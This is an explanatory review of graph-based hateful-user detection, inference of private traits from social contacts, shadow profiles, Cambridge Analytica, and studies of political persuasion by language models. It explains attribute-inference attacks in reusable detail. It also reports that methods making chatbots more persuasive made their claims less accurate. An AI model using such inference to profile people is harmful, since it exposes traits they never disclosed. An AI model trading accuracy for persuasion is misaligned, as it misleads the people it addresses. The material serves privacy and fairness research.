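The graph helps because about 41% of the hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users. These users also used fewer words about hate and anger than normal users did, so a word list would miss many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a platform could suspend people for "contextual" factors instead of anything specific they had written. They suggest using such models to find accounts that people or more specific methods would then assess. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018), an earlier paper on the same data, warns that judging whole accounts may miss people who post hate only occasionally.

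### Changing a user's words but keeping the neighbours

In *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at what the graph contributes. They reused the Twitter data and labelled 798 users of Gab, a loosely moderated social network, of whom 423 were hateful. Their best model was AGNN, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.791 on Gab and 0.780 on Twitter when trained on only 5% of the labelled accounts, about 40 people on Gab. The best text-only model scored 0.733 and 0.715.

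On Twitter, a method that used only retweet links scored 0.757 with the same number of labels, so someone who wanted to sort users by their associations would hardly need to read their tweets.

The researchers then examined up to 20 users whom AGNN classified correctly and the text model did not. On average, seven of the ten neighbours with the most influence on AGNN's decision were hateful. Among users whom only the text model classified correctly, six of the ten were not hateful. AGNN could therefore miss hateful people who had mostly harmless contacts.

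Das and colleagues replaced the numbers representing each hateful Gab user's posts with the average for non-hateful users, but left the links between users unchanged. AGNN still flagged 51% of the hateful users it had previously caught, so in about half of these cases the user's neighbours were enough to get them labelled hateful even when their own posts looked harmless.

Everyone in this part of the test was hateful, so the result does not show how often AGNN wrongly flags innocent people with hateful contacts. Measuring that would have required a separate test on harmless users with many hateful neighbours, such as journalists, researchers or relatives. In the reverse experiment, non-hateful users received the average text of hateful ones. AGNN then cleared only 7% of those it had previously cleared, so text still had a strong influence.

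The study probably also made the Gab task easier by leaving out ambiguous people, whom a platform is most likely to misjudge. Two annotators read 900 profiles, and the researchers dropped the ones on which the annotators disagreed.

When Das and colleagues later tracked hatred over 21 months, they kept every hateful label the model applied permanently, because they considered it safe to assume that no hateful user on Gab would stop being hateful. They also checked by hand ten users the model had labelled hateful and found that eight labels were correct. A permanent label may do little harm in a study of trends, but on a working platform it would leave the other two users with no way to have the label removed.

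### Graphs that leave people out

More recent systems show that a graph model does not have to judge people by whom they know. In *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, Chen and Yu (2025) classified comments from Wikipedia discussions using a graph that joins comments with similar wording. About ten or more crowdworkers had judged most comments for toxicity, aggression and personal attacks. The model outperformed 12 large language models of the time at a lower cost.

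In Chen and Yu's graph, a user's friends have no direct effect on the result, although people who write alike may still affect one another's scores. DeTox-Fed, a system Leonidou and colleagues described in 2026, falls between this approach and one based on social ties, because it labels conversations rather than people but links conversations that share participants. Chen and Yu did not compare their graph with one built from social ties, so their results do not show how much accuracy a platform would lose by ignoring them.

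### Who bears the errors

A classifier can perform well overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group, often because of language. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, warn that a model trained on comments from a narrow range of people will learn their dialects and generalise badly to others. A word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another, and annotators who do not speak the dialect may mark the greeting as abuse.

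Das and colleagues found the same problem between platforms when they trained a text model on Gab and tested it on Twitter, where people also use offensive words without hateful intent. Its precision on hateful users was only 0.22, so almost four in five of the people it flagged were not hateful. AGNN's precision was 0.58. Part of the drop in precision from Gab to Twitter comes from the lower share of hateful accounts in the Twitter data, and the test did not separate users by dialect. The test still shows that a model can be unreliable when it judges people by the language of a different community.

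Graph models can spread labelling errors between connected users. Speakers of a dialect often follow one another, so if a classifier wrongly scores some of them as toxic, averaging over neighbours will raise the scores of the rest, including those who never post. To detect this, an auditor can compare the false positive rate (the share of harmless accounts that the model flags) across groups, since overall precision would hide the difference.

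Community detection needs other measures because it may not label individuals. One option is to compare each true group with the detected group that overlaps with it most, dividing the number of people in both by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. In the ring of 24 groups, the division with the highest modularity merges each group of five with a neighbouring group, so every group scores 5/10, or 0.5. If a large group in the same network scored 1, the difference of 0.5 would measure how much less accurately the method detected small groups.

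The resolution limit makes this kind of unfairness likely. When Peixoto added one large community to an artificial network of small ones, maximizing modularity merged some of the small communities and split the large one. On a real platform, a small religious group could be merged with a neighboring militant group and get the same label. An auditor can calculate these scores only where the true groups are known, which usually means artificial networks.

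Under another measure of fairness, every detected community should contain, say, men and women in the same proportions as the population. This may suit assigning people to teams, but it makes less sense for describing a social network, where homophily produces lopsided groups. Forcing those groups into balance would misrepresent who talks to whom.

### Rules for using information about people's communities

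Mishra (who worked at Facebook), Yannakoudakis and Shutova reviewed abuse detectors that use information about a comment's author or the author's contacts. The benefit varied widely. In one set of racist, sexist and harmless tweets, adding the author's gender raised F1 from 73.89% to 73.93%. Adding the follower network to a text model raised F1 from 72.09% to 82.75% on sexist tweets and from 72.28% to 75.09% on racist tweets.

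One proposal sets out five ethical considerations for designers of models that profile users to detect abusive comments. Designers should not let a trait such as gender or race determine the outcome. They should check their data for bias, including datasets where a few people wrote most of the comments or where a user's harmless comments are missing. They should prevent outsiders from observing which groups the model rates as more likely to be abusive, since opponents could exploit this by reporting harmless comments from those groups. They should consider whether publishing a model would expose its users. They should also state the model's purpose, which should preferably be to classify comments rather than people, because someone with a record of abuse might be trying to make amends.

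Mishra and colleagues also set out what an adequate explanation of a decision should contain:

- evidence that the author did or did not intend abuse;
- the abusive phrases, if any;
- the person or group that the comment targets;
- the stereotype behind it.

Different people need different explanations. An engineer can use a tool that ranks the features or neighbours behind a decision. Someone whose comment was removed may not accept highlighted words as a reason, so the researchers suggest also showing which rule from a prepared list the comment broke. They advise caution about offering a polite rewrite of the comment, because this could seem paternalistic.

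The proposals address several dangers in the hateful-user studies, but one of their weaknesses is the assumption that patterns learned from a social graph are safer than a simple trait such as gender. Because of homophily, a graph can serve as a proxy for that trait. Mishra and colleagues themselves report that a model relying only on follower links had made faulty generalisations, and that adding tweet content improved its precision.

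A comment classifier can also end up classifying people, if an author's profile raises the score of everything that author writes. An auditor could test for this by submitting the same comment under different profiles. Some differences in score would be justified, because a joke about women drivers can mean something different when a woman is mocking herself than when a man tells it. But the same reasoning could make a harmless political remark punishable only when a member of a distrusted group writes it.

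None of the four elements of an explanation shows users how much their contacts counted against them. Someone like Nadia could receive a list of phrases and a rule even though her contacts had been the deciding factor. An honest explanation would disclose their effect, for example by giving the score with and without network information. But naming those contacts would reveal the labels on their accounts, and disclosing which communities raise a score would give opponents information the researchers want to withhold. A platform could partly resolve this conflict by telling the user the size of the network's effect and giving the names only to an independent reviewer.

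### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a platform flags hateful accounts using text, neighbours' labels and detected communities, and an outside auditor has access to the model and the data. The auditor first reads the definition of "hateful", because the statistical tests do not assess this definition, and even a government's classifier for opposition supporters could pass them all.

The platform's algorithm has found 40 communities, with a modularity of 0.52. The auditor shuffles the links 1,000 times, keeping each account's number of links, and the modularity the algorithm finds never exceeds 0.47. The network is therefore not purely random, but individual communities could still be due to chance. One community of 300 accounts has a particularly strong effect on the model's scores. Over 100 runs of the algorithm, two of its members are placed in the same community only 35% of the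 time on average, and a degree-corrected block model does not find the group at all, so the auditor tells the platform to stop using this community.

The next test checks whether the model still works on accounts from later months. The platform trained the model on accounts from January to June and tested it on others from the same months, reporting a recall of 85% and a precision of 60%. Slang and friendships have changed since June, so the auditor draws 10,000 new accounts at random in October, and annotators label them without seeing the model's scores. Using October's suspensions as labels would be circular, because moderators may have suspended people whom the model flagged. Of the 10,000 accounts, 200 are hateful. The model flags 140 of these and 176 others, so its recall has fallen to 70% and its precision to 44%.

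The auditor then separates the results by dialect, using information the account holders volunteered, since inferring their dialect would mean profiling them again. Finally, the auditor retrains the model without neighbours' labels or communities. Setting those features to zero in the old model would be a poor test because that model had learned to rely on them.

| Model and dialect group | Hateful accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Precision |
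|---|---|---|---|
| With association features, majority | 112 of 160 | 78 of 7,840 | 59% |
| With association features, minority | 28 of 40 | 98 of 1,960 | 22% |
| Without them, majority | 96 of 160 | 78 of 7,840 | 55% |
| Without them, minority | 24 of 40 | 39 of 1,960 | 38% |

The original model flags 5% of harmless minority-dialect speakers but only 1% of harmless majority-dialect speakers. Comparing only recall would make the model look fair, because it flags 70% of hateful accounts in both groups. Recall in the minority group is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, because it is based on 40 people. That group's false positive rate is based on 1,960 people and has a margin of about one point.

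Without the association features, the false positive rate for minority speakers falls to 2%, which removes three quarters of the gap. The remaining difference probably comes from the text, so the platform should have speakers of the dialect check the training labels. The retrained model misses 20 more hateful accounts and wrongly flags 59 fewer people, all of them in the minority group. The platform might reasonably keep the association features if a flag only sends an account to human review. But if a flag leads to automatic suspension, keeping them would mean that those 59 people lose their accounts largely because of who they know.

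## Inferring private traits from friends and groups

A platform that scores accounts by their contacts can also use those contacts to predict traits that people have not disclosed, which is called attribute inference.

Suppose Lena has never mentioned her politics online, but ten of her friends have. Eight support party A and two support party B. An observer starts with even odds on Lena and assumes that each friend has a 0.7 probability of sharing her view. If Lena supports A, the chance that any one friend also does is 0.7, and if she supports B, it is 0.3. Each friend who supports A therefore multiplies the odds that she does too by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each friend who supports B divides them by the same amount:

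odds = (7/3)^8 / (7/3)^2 = (7/3)^6 ≈ 161

Odds of 161 to 1 are a probability of about 99.4%. A single friend would have given only 70%.

This multiplication treats each friend as separate evidence, but Lena's friends may influence one another. If the ten friends are five couples and partners always agree, the observer has four pieces of evidence for A and one for B, and the probability that Lena supports A drops to about 93%. If all eight A supporters work in the same office, where nearly everyone supports A, they may provide no more evidence than one friend would. The two B supporters would then outweigh them, and the probability would be 30%.

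An observer could test the calculation on people whose views are known. If only 85 of every 100 people with a score of 99% turn out to support A, the method is overconfident.

### Finding the rest of a dormitory

Friends do cluster in this way. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) collected Facebook links among students at Rice University in Texas and looked up the students in its directories. Rice assigns its undergraduates at random to nine residential colleges, where they live and eat together. Linked undergraduates were about 4.5 times as likely to share a college as chance would predict, so ten friends from one college are likely to know one another.

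The researchers used these clusters to infer traits. They gave a community detection algorithm the colleges of 20% of the 1,220 undergraduates, with those from the same college placed in one group. The algorithm then sorted the rest. The groups scored above 0.8 for agreement with the real colleges, where 1 is a perfect match. Mislove and colleagues describe this as over 80% accuracy, but the score does not measure the share of students placed in the right group.

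In a second test, the researchers started with 20% of one college's members and added students one at a time. They continued as long as each addition raised the share of the group's links that stayed inside the group, relative to the share expected by chance. The method found over 80% of the remaining members, and over 95% of the students it picked out belonged to the college.

The same approach failed to infer undergraduates' majors. Students at Rice take courses in many departments and often choose a major late, so people with the same major do not form a community.

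The method also worked less well outside the university. In a Facebook network of 63,000 people in New Orleans, the researchers found 7,203 traits that at least 15 people had listed, from high schools to favourite films. They tested only the 92 that corresponded to clearly separate communities. Starting with a quarter of a group's members, they found about three quarters of the rest, with a precision of 35%. The true precision may be higher, since they counted people who had left the field blank as errors. Linked users were 53 times as likely to share a high school as chance would predict, but only 1.9 times as likely to share political views.

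### What a person's groups reveal

Someone with a private profile may still appear on the public membership lists of groups. In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor compared what friends and groups reveal about a person's private traits. They hid half the profiles in several datasets and tried to infer the missing trait for each person. The table shows the share of people they classified correctly.

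| Information used | Flickr: country | Facebook: gender | Facebook: political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Most common answer among friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Which particular people are friends | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Groups | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, friends' countries were almost useless for predicting a user's own country because only 23.5% of links joined people from the same country. But a classifier that learned from who a user's friends were, rather than where they lived, was right more than half the time. This is plausibly because some accounts attract followers from one country, even if their owners live elsewhere. A profiler can therefore learn from links even when homophily is weak, as the EM-USER gender results also suggested.

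Groups revealed even more, especially those with members mostly from one country. Zheleva and Getoor measured this by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a group's known members from each country. Entropy is 0 if everyone comes from the same country and 1 if members are split evenly between two. A group with 90% of its members from one country and 10% from another scores about 0.47. Using only groups that scored at most 0.5, the researchers could predict the country of about half of the private users, and 83.6% of these predictions were correct. One useful group was named "::PONX::", after a Mexican magazine, and membership in it suggested Mexico as the likely home of a user who claimed to be from all over the world.

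Political views were much harder to infer. The Facebook data covered first-year students at a small college, and their favourite books, films and music served as the groups. Predictions based on these groups were worse than guessing that every student was liberal.

Zheleva and Getoor also applied their group method to BibSonomy, a bookmarking site, where it identified spammers from the tags they used. Almost all the users it labelled as spammers were in fact spammers.

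### Combining friends with behaviour

*You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) uses people's behaviour as well as their friendships to infer private traits. The attacker in its threat model could be a criminal, an advertiser, a data broker, the platform itself or a surveillance agency, and needs only public data. Hiding a friend list offers limited protection, because a friendship is still visible if the other person's list is public. The threat model assumes that neither users nor the platform adds false information to mislead the attacker.

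Gong and Liu combined the profiles and friendships of 1.1 million users of Google+, a former social network, with the same people's reviews of apps, books and films on Google Play. Their method, a vote distribution attack, has two phases:

1. The person under investigation starts with a fixed number of votes. In each round, everyone who holds votes passes them on to friends, to people who reviewed the same items and to people who disclosed the same traits. A tenth of the votes go back to the person under investigation.
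2. Once the totals settle, each person's votes are split among the traits that person disclosed, such as cities. The city with the most votes is the prediction.

The first phase repeats one calculation:

s_new = αe + (1 − α)Mᵀs_old

Here s lists how many votes each person holds, M gives the share of votes each person passes to every other person, and e assigns all the votes to the person under investigation. The returning share, α, is 0.1. If α were zero, the votes would eventually settle into the same distribution wherever they started, and everyone would get the same prediction.

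Suppose the attacker wants to know where Omar has lived, and three people end up with 50, 30 and 20 votes. The first has lived in Lyon and Turin, so each city gets 25 votes. The second has lived in Turin and the third in Lyon. Turin wins by 55 votes to 45.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,050 people by hiding traits those people had disclosed. In 57% of cases, it correctly named a city where the person had lived. On average across cities, employers and majors, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with roughly 36% for the best method based on friends and 21% for the best based on reviews.

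The attacker can also act only on the clearest results. In the half of cases where the leading cities were furthest ahead of the rest, over 92% of the predictions were correct, which means that only about 22% were correct in the other half. Anyone who bought the complete list without the confidence scores could not tell the two halves apart.

### People who never joined

People without an account may still appear in the phone or email contact lists that their friends upload. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of shadow profile. A partial shadow profile contains traits that a platform infers about a member who chose not to share them, while a full one describes someone who never joined.

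A bug in 2013 revealed that Facebook had been storing email addresses and phone numbers from its members' contact lists and attaching them to other people's accounts. According to Sarigol and colleagues, company officials argued that this did not breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily. The episode involved contact details and does not show that Facebook inferred traits such as sexual orientation.

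Sarigol and colleagues used public profiles from Friendster, an early social network, to test whether a platform could infer private traits from a person's connections. About a million users had stated a romantic interest in men, women or both. The researchers hid some of these answers and trained a random forest to predict them from the traits of people up to three links away.

For women interested only in women, precision reached 60%, but recall was only 2% to 4%. These women made up about 2% of the people in the test, or 200 in every 10,000. At 3% recall, the model would find six of them and wrongly label four other people. All ten could be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

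Friendster numbered its accounts in the order in which people joined, so researchers can reconstruct what the site could have known about someone before they became a member. *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) used this to test how well the site could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. This makes sense because the platform learns of a link to a person only when a friend both joins and uploads their contacts. If twice as many of a person's friends join and the share who upload their contacts also doubles, the platform has four times as many links to that person.

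Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, repeated the exercise on a site that was still running. For each of 1,017 Twitter users, they kept only the contacts who had joined before that user and used Twitter's phone app, which they took as a sign that the contacts had shared their address books. They guessed that each user lived in the city most common among these contacts. The guess was right 32% of the time, and half the guesses were within 69 kilometres.

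Guesses based on random Twitter users had a median error of 6,309 kilometres. Those users came from all over the world, so the comparison may exaggerate how informative a person's contacts are. A comparison with random people from the same country might be fairer. The researchers also tried to predict what people's short biographies said. They did no better than chance overall, but had some success for people with more contacts than average.

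A platform may even be able to infer a friendship between two people who have never joined. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that members' friendships and email contacts could reveal many of the relationships between pairs of non-members who were both known to the same member.

These studies show what companies could do, but Garcia and colleagues say they found no evidence that companies keep such profiles. Everyone in their test eventually joined Twitter. People who never join may have different friends, or fewer friends on the platform, so the results may not hold for them.

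### How much contacts' posts can predict

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimated that a person's contacts alone provide about 95% of the predictive accuracy available when the person's own posts are included. This does not mean a profiler could infer 95% of someone's traits.

The researchers collected about 31 million tweets from 927 people and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They then estimated how uncertain someone would be about a person's next word after reading all the earlier ones:

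h = N log₂ N / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

N is the number of words the person wrote, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at word i, that had not appeared before. People who repeat themselves have longer runs and a lower h. An h of 6 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among 2⁶, or 64, equally likely words. To measure what contacts reveal, the researchers searched the contacts' earlier tweets for runs of the person's words.

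From h, they calculated the largest share of next words that any method could predict. This limit averaged about 53% using a person's own earlier tweets, and tweets from eight or nine contacts were enough to match it. Extrapolating to a large number of contacts gave a limit of 60.8%, or 64.0% with the person's own tweets included. Dividing 60.8 by 64.0 gives the 95%.

Part of this is because everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts' tweets with those of random people, the limit was still 51.2%, or 80% of the 64.0% found with real contacts. Real contacts therefore added 12.8 percentage points. The study did not test whether anyone could infer religion, politics or any other trait from these words.

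### Why one person's consent is not enough

Platforms ask each user to agree to terms that also affect other people. Lena has not agreed to reveal her politics, but each of her friends was entitled to reveal their own. If one of the eight A supporters deleted that information, the simple calculation would still give 98.6%, and if three did, it would give 93%. Lena cannot protect herself by staying silent, and none of her friends can do much for her alone. Requiring consent from everyone a disclosure might affect would let her prevent her friends from talking about their own politics.

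App permissions have created the same problem on a much larger scale. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* models the Facebook app that supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The app collected data about the people who installed it and their friends. According to the model, 270,000 installations would have exposed 68 million profiles, close to the 70.6 million US accounts that Facebook later reported. More than 99% of the people exposed would never have installed the app. A million installations, nearly four times as many, would have exposed an estimated 94.8 million people. That is only about 40% more, because many of the new users' friends would already have been exposed.

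Garcia and colleagues compare these effects to an externality, a harm to people outside a transaction. They call for laws and ways of managing data that do not rely only on individual choices. Such rules could limit what platforms collect about non-members or which traits they may infer, whatever members agree to.

Individual choices still matter to some extent. Zheleva and Getoor found that their group method stopped working if people with private profiles avoided groups dominated by one country, but those may be the groups an emigrant most wants to join. Writing to fewer people may not help. In Bagrow and colleagues' data, contacts who often mentioned a person revealed more about that person's future posts, but how often the person mentioned those contacts made almost no difference.

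### From traits to identities

Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, distinguish attribute disclosure, which reveals something new about a person, from identity disclosure, which reveals whom a record belongs to. They give the example of Netflix, which published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers after removing their names. Researchers matched some of the records to public profiles on IMDb.

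Attribute inference can make such matches easier. Gong and Liu considered 70 cities, 62 majors and 78 employers. If every combination were equally common, knowing all three traits would narrow 1.1 million people down to about three. An attacker could then look for these people on another site or in voter records, so even harmless traits can help reveal who someone is. However, inferred traits are often wrong. If each were correct 43% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be correct for only about 8% of people.

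Language models remove much of the work that earlier methods required. Gong and Liu had to merge entries such as "CS" and "Computer Science" by hand. A general-purpose language model can recognise both, and can also pick up clues from ordinary sentences, such as a complaint about a local train line. Bagrow and colleagues described how someone could train a language model to imitate a user and then check how likely it is to make certain statements about a political party. This could produce a political profile of a person who had never stated a view, but the profile would be a guess about what the person might write, and they might hold a different opinion or none.

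Linking a pseudonymous account to a named one becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a model compares one pseudonymous account with a million named accounts and wrongly accepts one in 100,000. It will produce about ten false matches, even if it also finds the right person. Some pseudonymous users have no named account, in which case every match is false. A test that includes only people with both kinds of account would miss this problem.

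### How well the results apply to other people

Researchers can check their predictions only for people whose traits they know, usually because those people chose to disclose them. Only 8% of the Google+ users in Gong and Liu's data had listed one of the 70 cities, and everyone in the test had also reviewed at least five items. The method could not have been right about anyone who had lived only in other places. In the Friendster study, the researchers excluded more than half of the users from the test because those users had stated no romantic interest. The Rice study is less affected by this problem because its information came from university directories, although students could ask to be removed.

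Friends who disclose their politics may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of A supporters but only 30% of B supporters disclose theirs, and Lena has ten other friends who have disclosed nothing. Those ten are more likely to support B than the friends who disclosed are. Including them lowers the simple estimate from 99.4% to about 95%, even before correcting for friends who influence one another.

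Accuracy can also be high because there are few possible answers. A random guess about gender in the Facebook data would be right half the time, while a random guess among 55 countries on Flickr would be right less than 2% of the time. There may be little research on more sensitive traits. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, found only seven studies that predicted sexual orientation, two of them based on Friendster.

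Some predictions also go out of date faster than others. A person who once lived in Turin will always have lived there, but can change political parties or lose touch with friends. Bagrow and colleagues warn that contacts' posts become less useful after someone leaves a platform, partly because the contacts no longer interact with that person. The data in these studies is old too. In 2008, Facebook's default settings let Rice students see one another's friend lists, which made it easy for outsiders to map the network. Facebook itself did not need those settings to map it.

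Political moderates are especially easy to misclassify. Of the 965 students in Zheleva and Getoor's political data, 545 were liberal and 210 moderate. Labeling every student liberal would be right for 56.5% of them but wrong for every moderate, and none of the methods tested was significantly more accurate overall. The 2025 study of Twitter's follow networks avoided this difficulty by leaving out people in the political middle.

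Lena might not support either party. Suppose half the population supports neither and has friends who are equally likely to support A or B, while the other half is evenly divided between the parties. With the same ten friends, the probability that Lena supports A falls from 99.4% to 72%, and there is a 27% chance that she supports neither. A list of A supporters compiled from people with friends like hers would therefore include many who support neither party.

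## Political targeting from Cambridge Analytica to generated messages

A campaign that has a list of probable party A supporters still has to use it to change votes. Successful targeting takes three steps. The campaign has to obtain data about people and their contacts, predict something useful from the data, and then change what those people think or do. Each step needs its own evidence, though stories about political targeting often treat all three as a single achievement. Cambridge Analytica, which became the centre of a scandal in 2018, certainly obtained the data, but it is much less clear how well it carried out the other two steps.

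### How one app reached tens of millions of people

In late 2013 or early 2014, Cambridge Analytica learned of research at Cambridge University that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. For example, liking the pages of George W. Bush, rap and hip-hop, and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality. This account comes from Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2019 ruling against the company.

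Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the university, already had a Facebook app. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about their users' friends, but let existing apps continue for another year, which made Kogan an attractive partner. In June, his company agreed to supply personality scores for people in 11 US states, and later covered the other 39.

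A survey firm recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app download their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, and Cambridge Analytica and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download their names "or any other identifiable information". The app still collected their Facebook IDs, which link directly to their profiles.

About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which also collected the names, birthdates, cities and likes of 50 to 65 million of their friends. In its final letter to Parliament, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reported that some 300,000 people worldwide had used the app. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every user. In the UK, the app had only 1,040 users by one of Facebook's counts but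 collected data about at least a million people. That is about 960 per British user, so the app probably got many of these people's data through friends abroad who used it.

In 2015, Cambridge Analytica held a graph database of 30 million Facebook users. The app collected friend lists only from its own users, so it could not have recorded a friendship between two people who had never used it. The ICO does not describe any search for communities in this graph. The company seems to have valued friendships mainly as a way to get data on more people.

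### From likes to voter records

The profiling had four steps:

1. Kogan trained an algorithm on the app's users, whose survey answers and likes he had.
2. He applied it to their friends, for whom he had only likes. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages.
3. His company matched people to voter records by name, date of birth and location.
4. Cambridge Analytica made further predictions, such as how partisan each voter was, and used the scores to find clusters of similar people who might receive the same advertisement.

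These clusters grouped voters with similar scores, unlike the communities that an algorithm finds in a friendship graph. Two voters in the same cluster might have had no friends in common.

The ICO examined 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to reconstruct the method. It found mostly standard machine learning, built with open-source software. The models had some success predicting the traits of people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, which would include nearly all of the roughly 30 million voters covered by Kogan's data. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about how its leaders described them in public. In its marketing material, the company claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. The ICO thought this might be an exaggeration. The files it listed included 3,000 data points on each of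 100 million people and ten personality measures on each of 30 million.

The FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people but made no finding about persuasion, and neither regulator found that the company had changed anyone's vote. The company was bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted the allegations as facts. The ruling on the app concerned the false promise to its users and contained no separate finding that the company had deceived their friends, who had received no promise because nobody had asked them. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, agreed in a settlement to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. Facebook paid $5 billion in a related US case and £500,000 in the UK.

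The ICO suspected that American campaigns, including the 2016 presidential campaign, had used some of the data, but could not establish which data they had used or where. It found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had written in 2018 that "we may never know whether individuals were unknowingly influenced", in a statement reproduced in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), an article from the Society for Computers and Law.

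Campaigns could target people this way without harvested data. Vote Leave, which campaigned for Brexit, gave personal data it held to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company. AggregateIQ used a standard Facebook tool to build "lookalike" audiences of users who resembled the people in the data. Facebook did the profiling, and the campaign never had to see anyone's likes. Blocking apps from collecting friends' data would not have stopped this, although political advertising rules can.

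### Tailored messages against one good message

A fair test of tailored messages compares them with the best single message for everyone, delivered in the same way. Comparing them with no message would attribute to tailoring any effect that an untailored message would also have had.

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) is probably the best evidence for tailoring in politics. The researchers tested advertisements about US policy issues in advance, then used machine learning to choose which one to show each kind of person. When all the advertisements were about the same issue, this strategy was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues studied. Choosing advertisements by more than one trait was not detectably more persuasive than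 using a single trait, so a campaign that knew only people's party might have done just as well as one with thousands of data points.

The best-known evidence for tailoring to personality comes from product advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues report that Facebook advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness produced up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw the advertisements, so the people who saw different versions may have differed in other ways. Advertising can also influence a cosmetics purchase more easily than a choice of party.

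With language models, a campaign no longer has to pay people to write thousands of tailored messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write political messages for an experiment with 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's traits shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

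*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's opinion and reasons for it, and others had been trained with additional details such as age and party. The table shows how much various changes added to the shift in opinion on a 100-point scale.

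| Change | Additional shift in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting each reply for predicted persuasiveness (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |

The benefit of personal information was statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points, but it did not exceed one point for any method. Telling the model to use facts added about five times as much. The facts were often less reliable, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

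This comparison may understate the effect of tailoring, since even a chatbot that starts with no information about a person can adapt to their replies. But it shows that giving the chatbot a file of personal data makes it only slightly more persuasive, so taking the file away would leave most of its persuasive power intact.

The participants also supplied their own opinions and traits, whereas a campaign would often have to infer them. Suppose a message matched to a trait shifts opinion by g points more than a generic message, while a mismatched one shifts it by l points less. If the campaign guesses the trait correctly with probability p, then

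average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × l

If g and l are both one point, a campaign that is always right gains one point on average, one that is right 70% of the time gains 0.4, and one that is right half the time gains nothing. Many people's political views are hard to infer, especially those of moderates, whom campaigns often most want to reach.

Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 equipped with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters who had none. This widely cited figure seems to contradict the small effects described above, but it combines the effect of the information with that of replacing a person with a machine. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the study and attributes the increase to personalisation. Its own design cannot separate the two effects either, because every persuasive message in it is personalised.

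The case for worrying about generated messages is stronger when it doesn't depend on tailoring. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign-style videos. Chatbots raised the share of people in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees available to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier experiment.

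The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words per conversation. Chen and colleagues paid people to take part and asked their opinions immediately afterwards. Outside a survey, a campaign would have to persuade people to talk to its chatbot, and the change in opinion fades over time. In the British experiments, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

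### Changing what members of a group see

A manipulator can also change whose opinions people see without changing the messages. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested this with a voting game in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019). They assigned players to two parties of equal size and placed them in a network that determined whose voting intentions each player could see. Players earned the most if their own party won by a large enough majority, less if the other party did, and nothing if there was a deadlock, so they had a reason to abandon their party if it seemed likely to lose.

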